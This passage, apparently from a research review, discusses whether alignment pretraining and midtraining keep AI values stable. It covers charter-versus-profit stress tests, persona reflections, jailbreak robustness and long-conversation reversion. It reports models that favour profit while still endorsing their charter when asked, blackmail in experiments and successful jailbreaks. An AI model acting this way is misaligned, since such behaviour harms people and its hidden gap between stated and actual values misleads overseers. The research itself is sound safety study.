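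When the motives conflicted in the final test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That fell to 13% when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored profit over the charter. The model still described and endorsed the charter when asked, so a drift study that relied on asking models about their values could miss a large change in their behavior.

Rules that appeared in midtraining but not in fine-tuning also carried over only partly. Midtraining raised compliance with such rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The type of later training also mattered. In a newer Gemma model, charter documents made a difference of 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these experiments used a single training run and one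 artificial task, so the exact numbers may not generalize.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* is more encouraging. It trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of the documents. In each reflection, an assistant comments on the text in light of a written set of values. Some models trained on these reflections from the start of pretraining, and others only during midtraining.

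After identical post-training, the models that had seen reflections from the start followed the written values more closely and made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Midtraining alone did little for either, although it improved resistance to jailbreaks. This conflicts with the base-model rates of Tice and colleagues, which favored late training. The conflict may arise because the two projects used different documents and tests, or because a strong effect on a base model may not survive post-training.

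The values were also more durable than the refusals. With a different marker introducing the assistant's turn, the models' resistance to jailbreaks collapsed, but their choices on questions about values hardly changed. Further training on chemistry texts weakened both, but the models with early reflections kept their lead on values. The success rate of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing 5% safety data into this training prevented most of the damage.

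This suggests measuring values and refusals separately when testing for drift. If a long conversation weakened the cues that lead a model to act as the Assistant, refusals might fail well before values did. The benefit also depended on post-training data that matched the persona from pretraining, and most of the improvement on the moral dilemmas disappeared with ordinary chat data.

Kutasov and colleagues provide the best evidence that such effects can last in a product. Documents about Claude's principles, combined with stories, reduced the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the advantage of training on such documents persisted through reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning used environments aimed at harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only math, coding and reasoning. The two results are compatible, because training that rewards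 good behavior may preserve a good prior that other training weakens.

There is also evidence that midtraining can shape what a model learns later. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand. A good prior seems to help most when post-training encourages the same behavior. Geodesic Research, which produced the study by Tice and colleagues, now says alignment pretraining is not "a one-size-fits-all solution" and is testing how well such priors withstand reinforcement learning in a 120-billion-parameter model.

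### The missing test on long conversations

None of these studies appears to have measured how the effect of alignment pretraining changes with conversation length. Tice and colleagues used single questions. The fine-tuning data in the stress test and the post-training data in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* consisted of single exchanges. OpenAI came closest, with a test in which the model wrote the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations. But OpenAI selected conversations that tended to produce deception and did not compare short ones with long ones.

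The models that produced the negative results might still be the best ones for a test. OpenAI's aligned and misaligned versions had the same post-training and behaved alike on most chat tests, but their base models were trained differently. If long conversations cause reversion, the two versions should gradually diverge as each moves toward its own base model. Degradation should affect them about equally. Researchers would first have to check that the two base models behave differently on the chosen questions after the same transcript.

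The stress test offers a similar opportunity. The model that followed its charter only 13% of the time had learned from a handful of fine-tuning examples to favor profit. If its base model still favors the charter after a long transcript, reversion should make the chat model follow the charter more often as the conversation gets longer.
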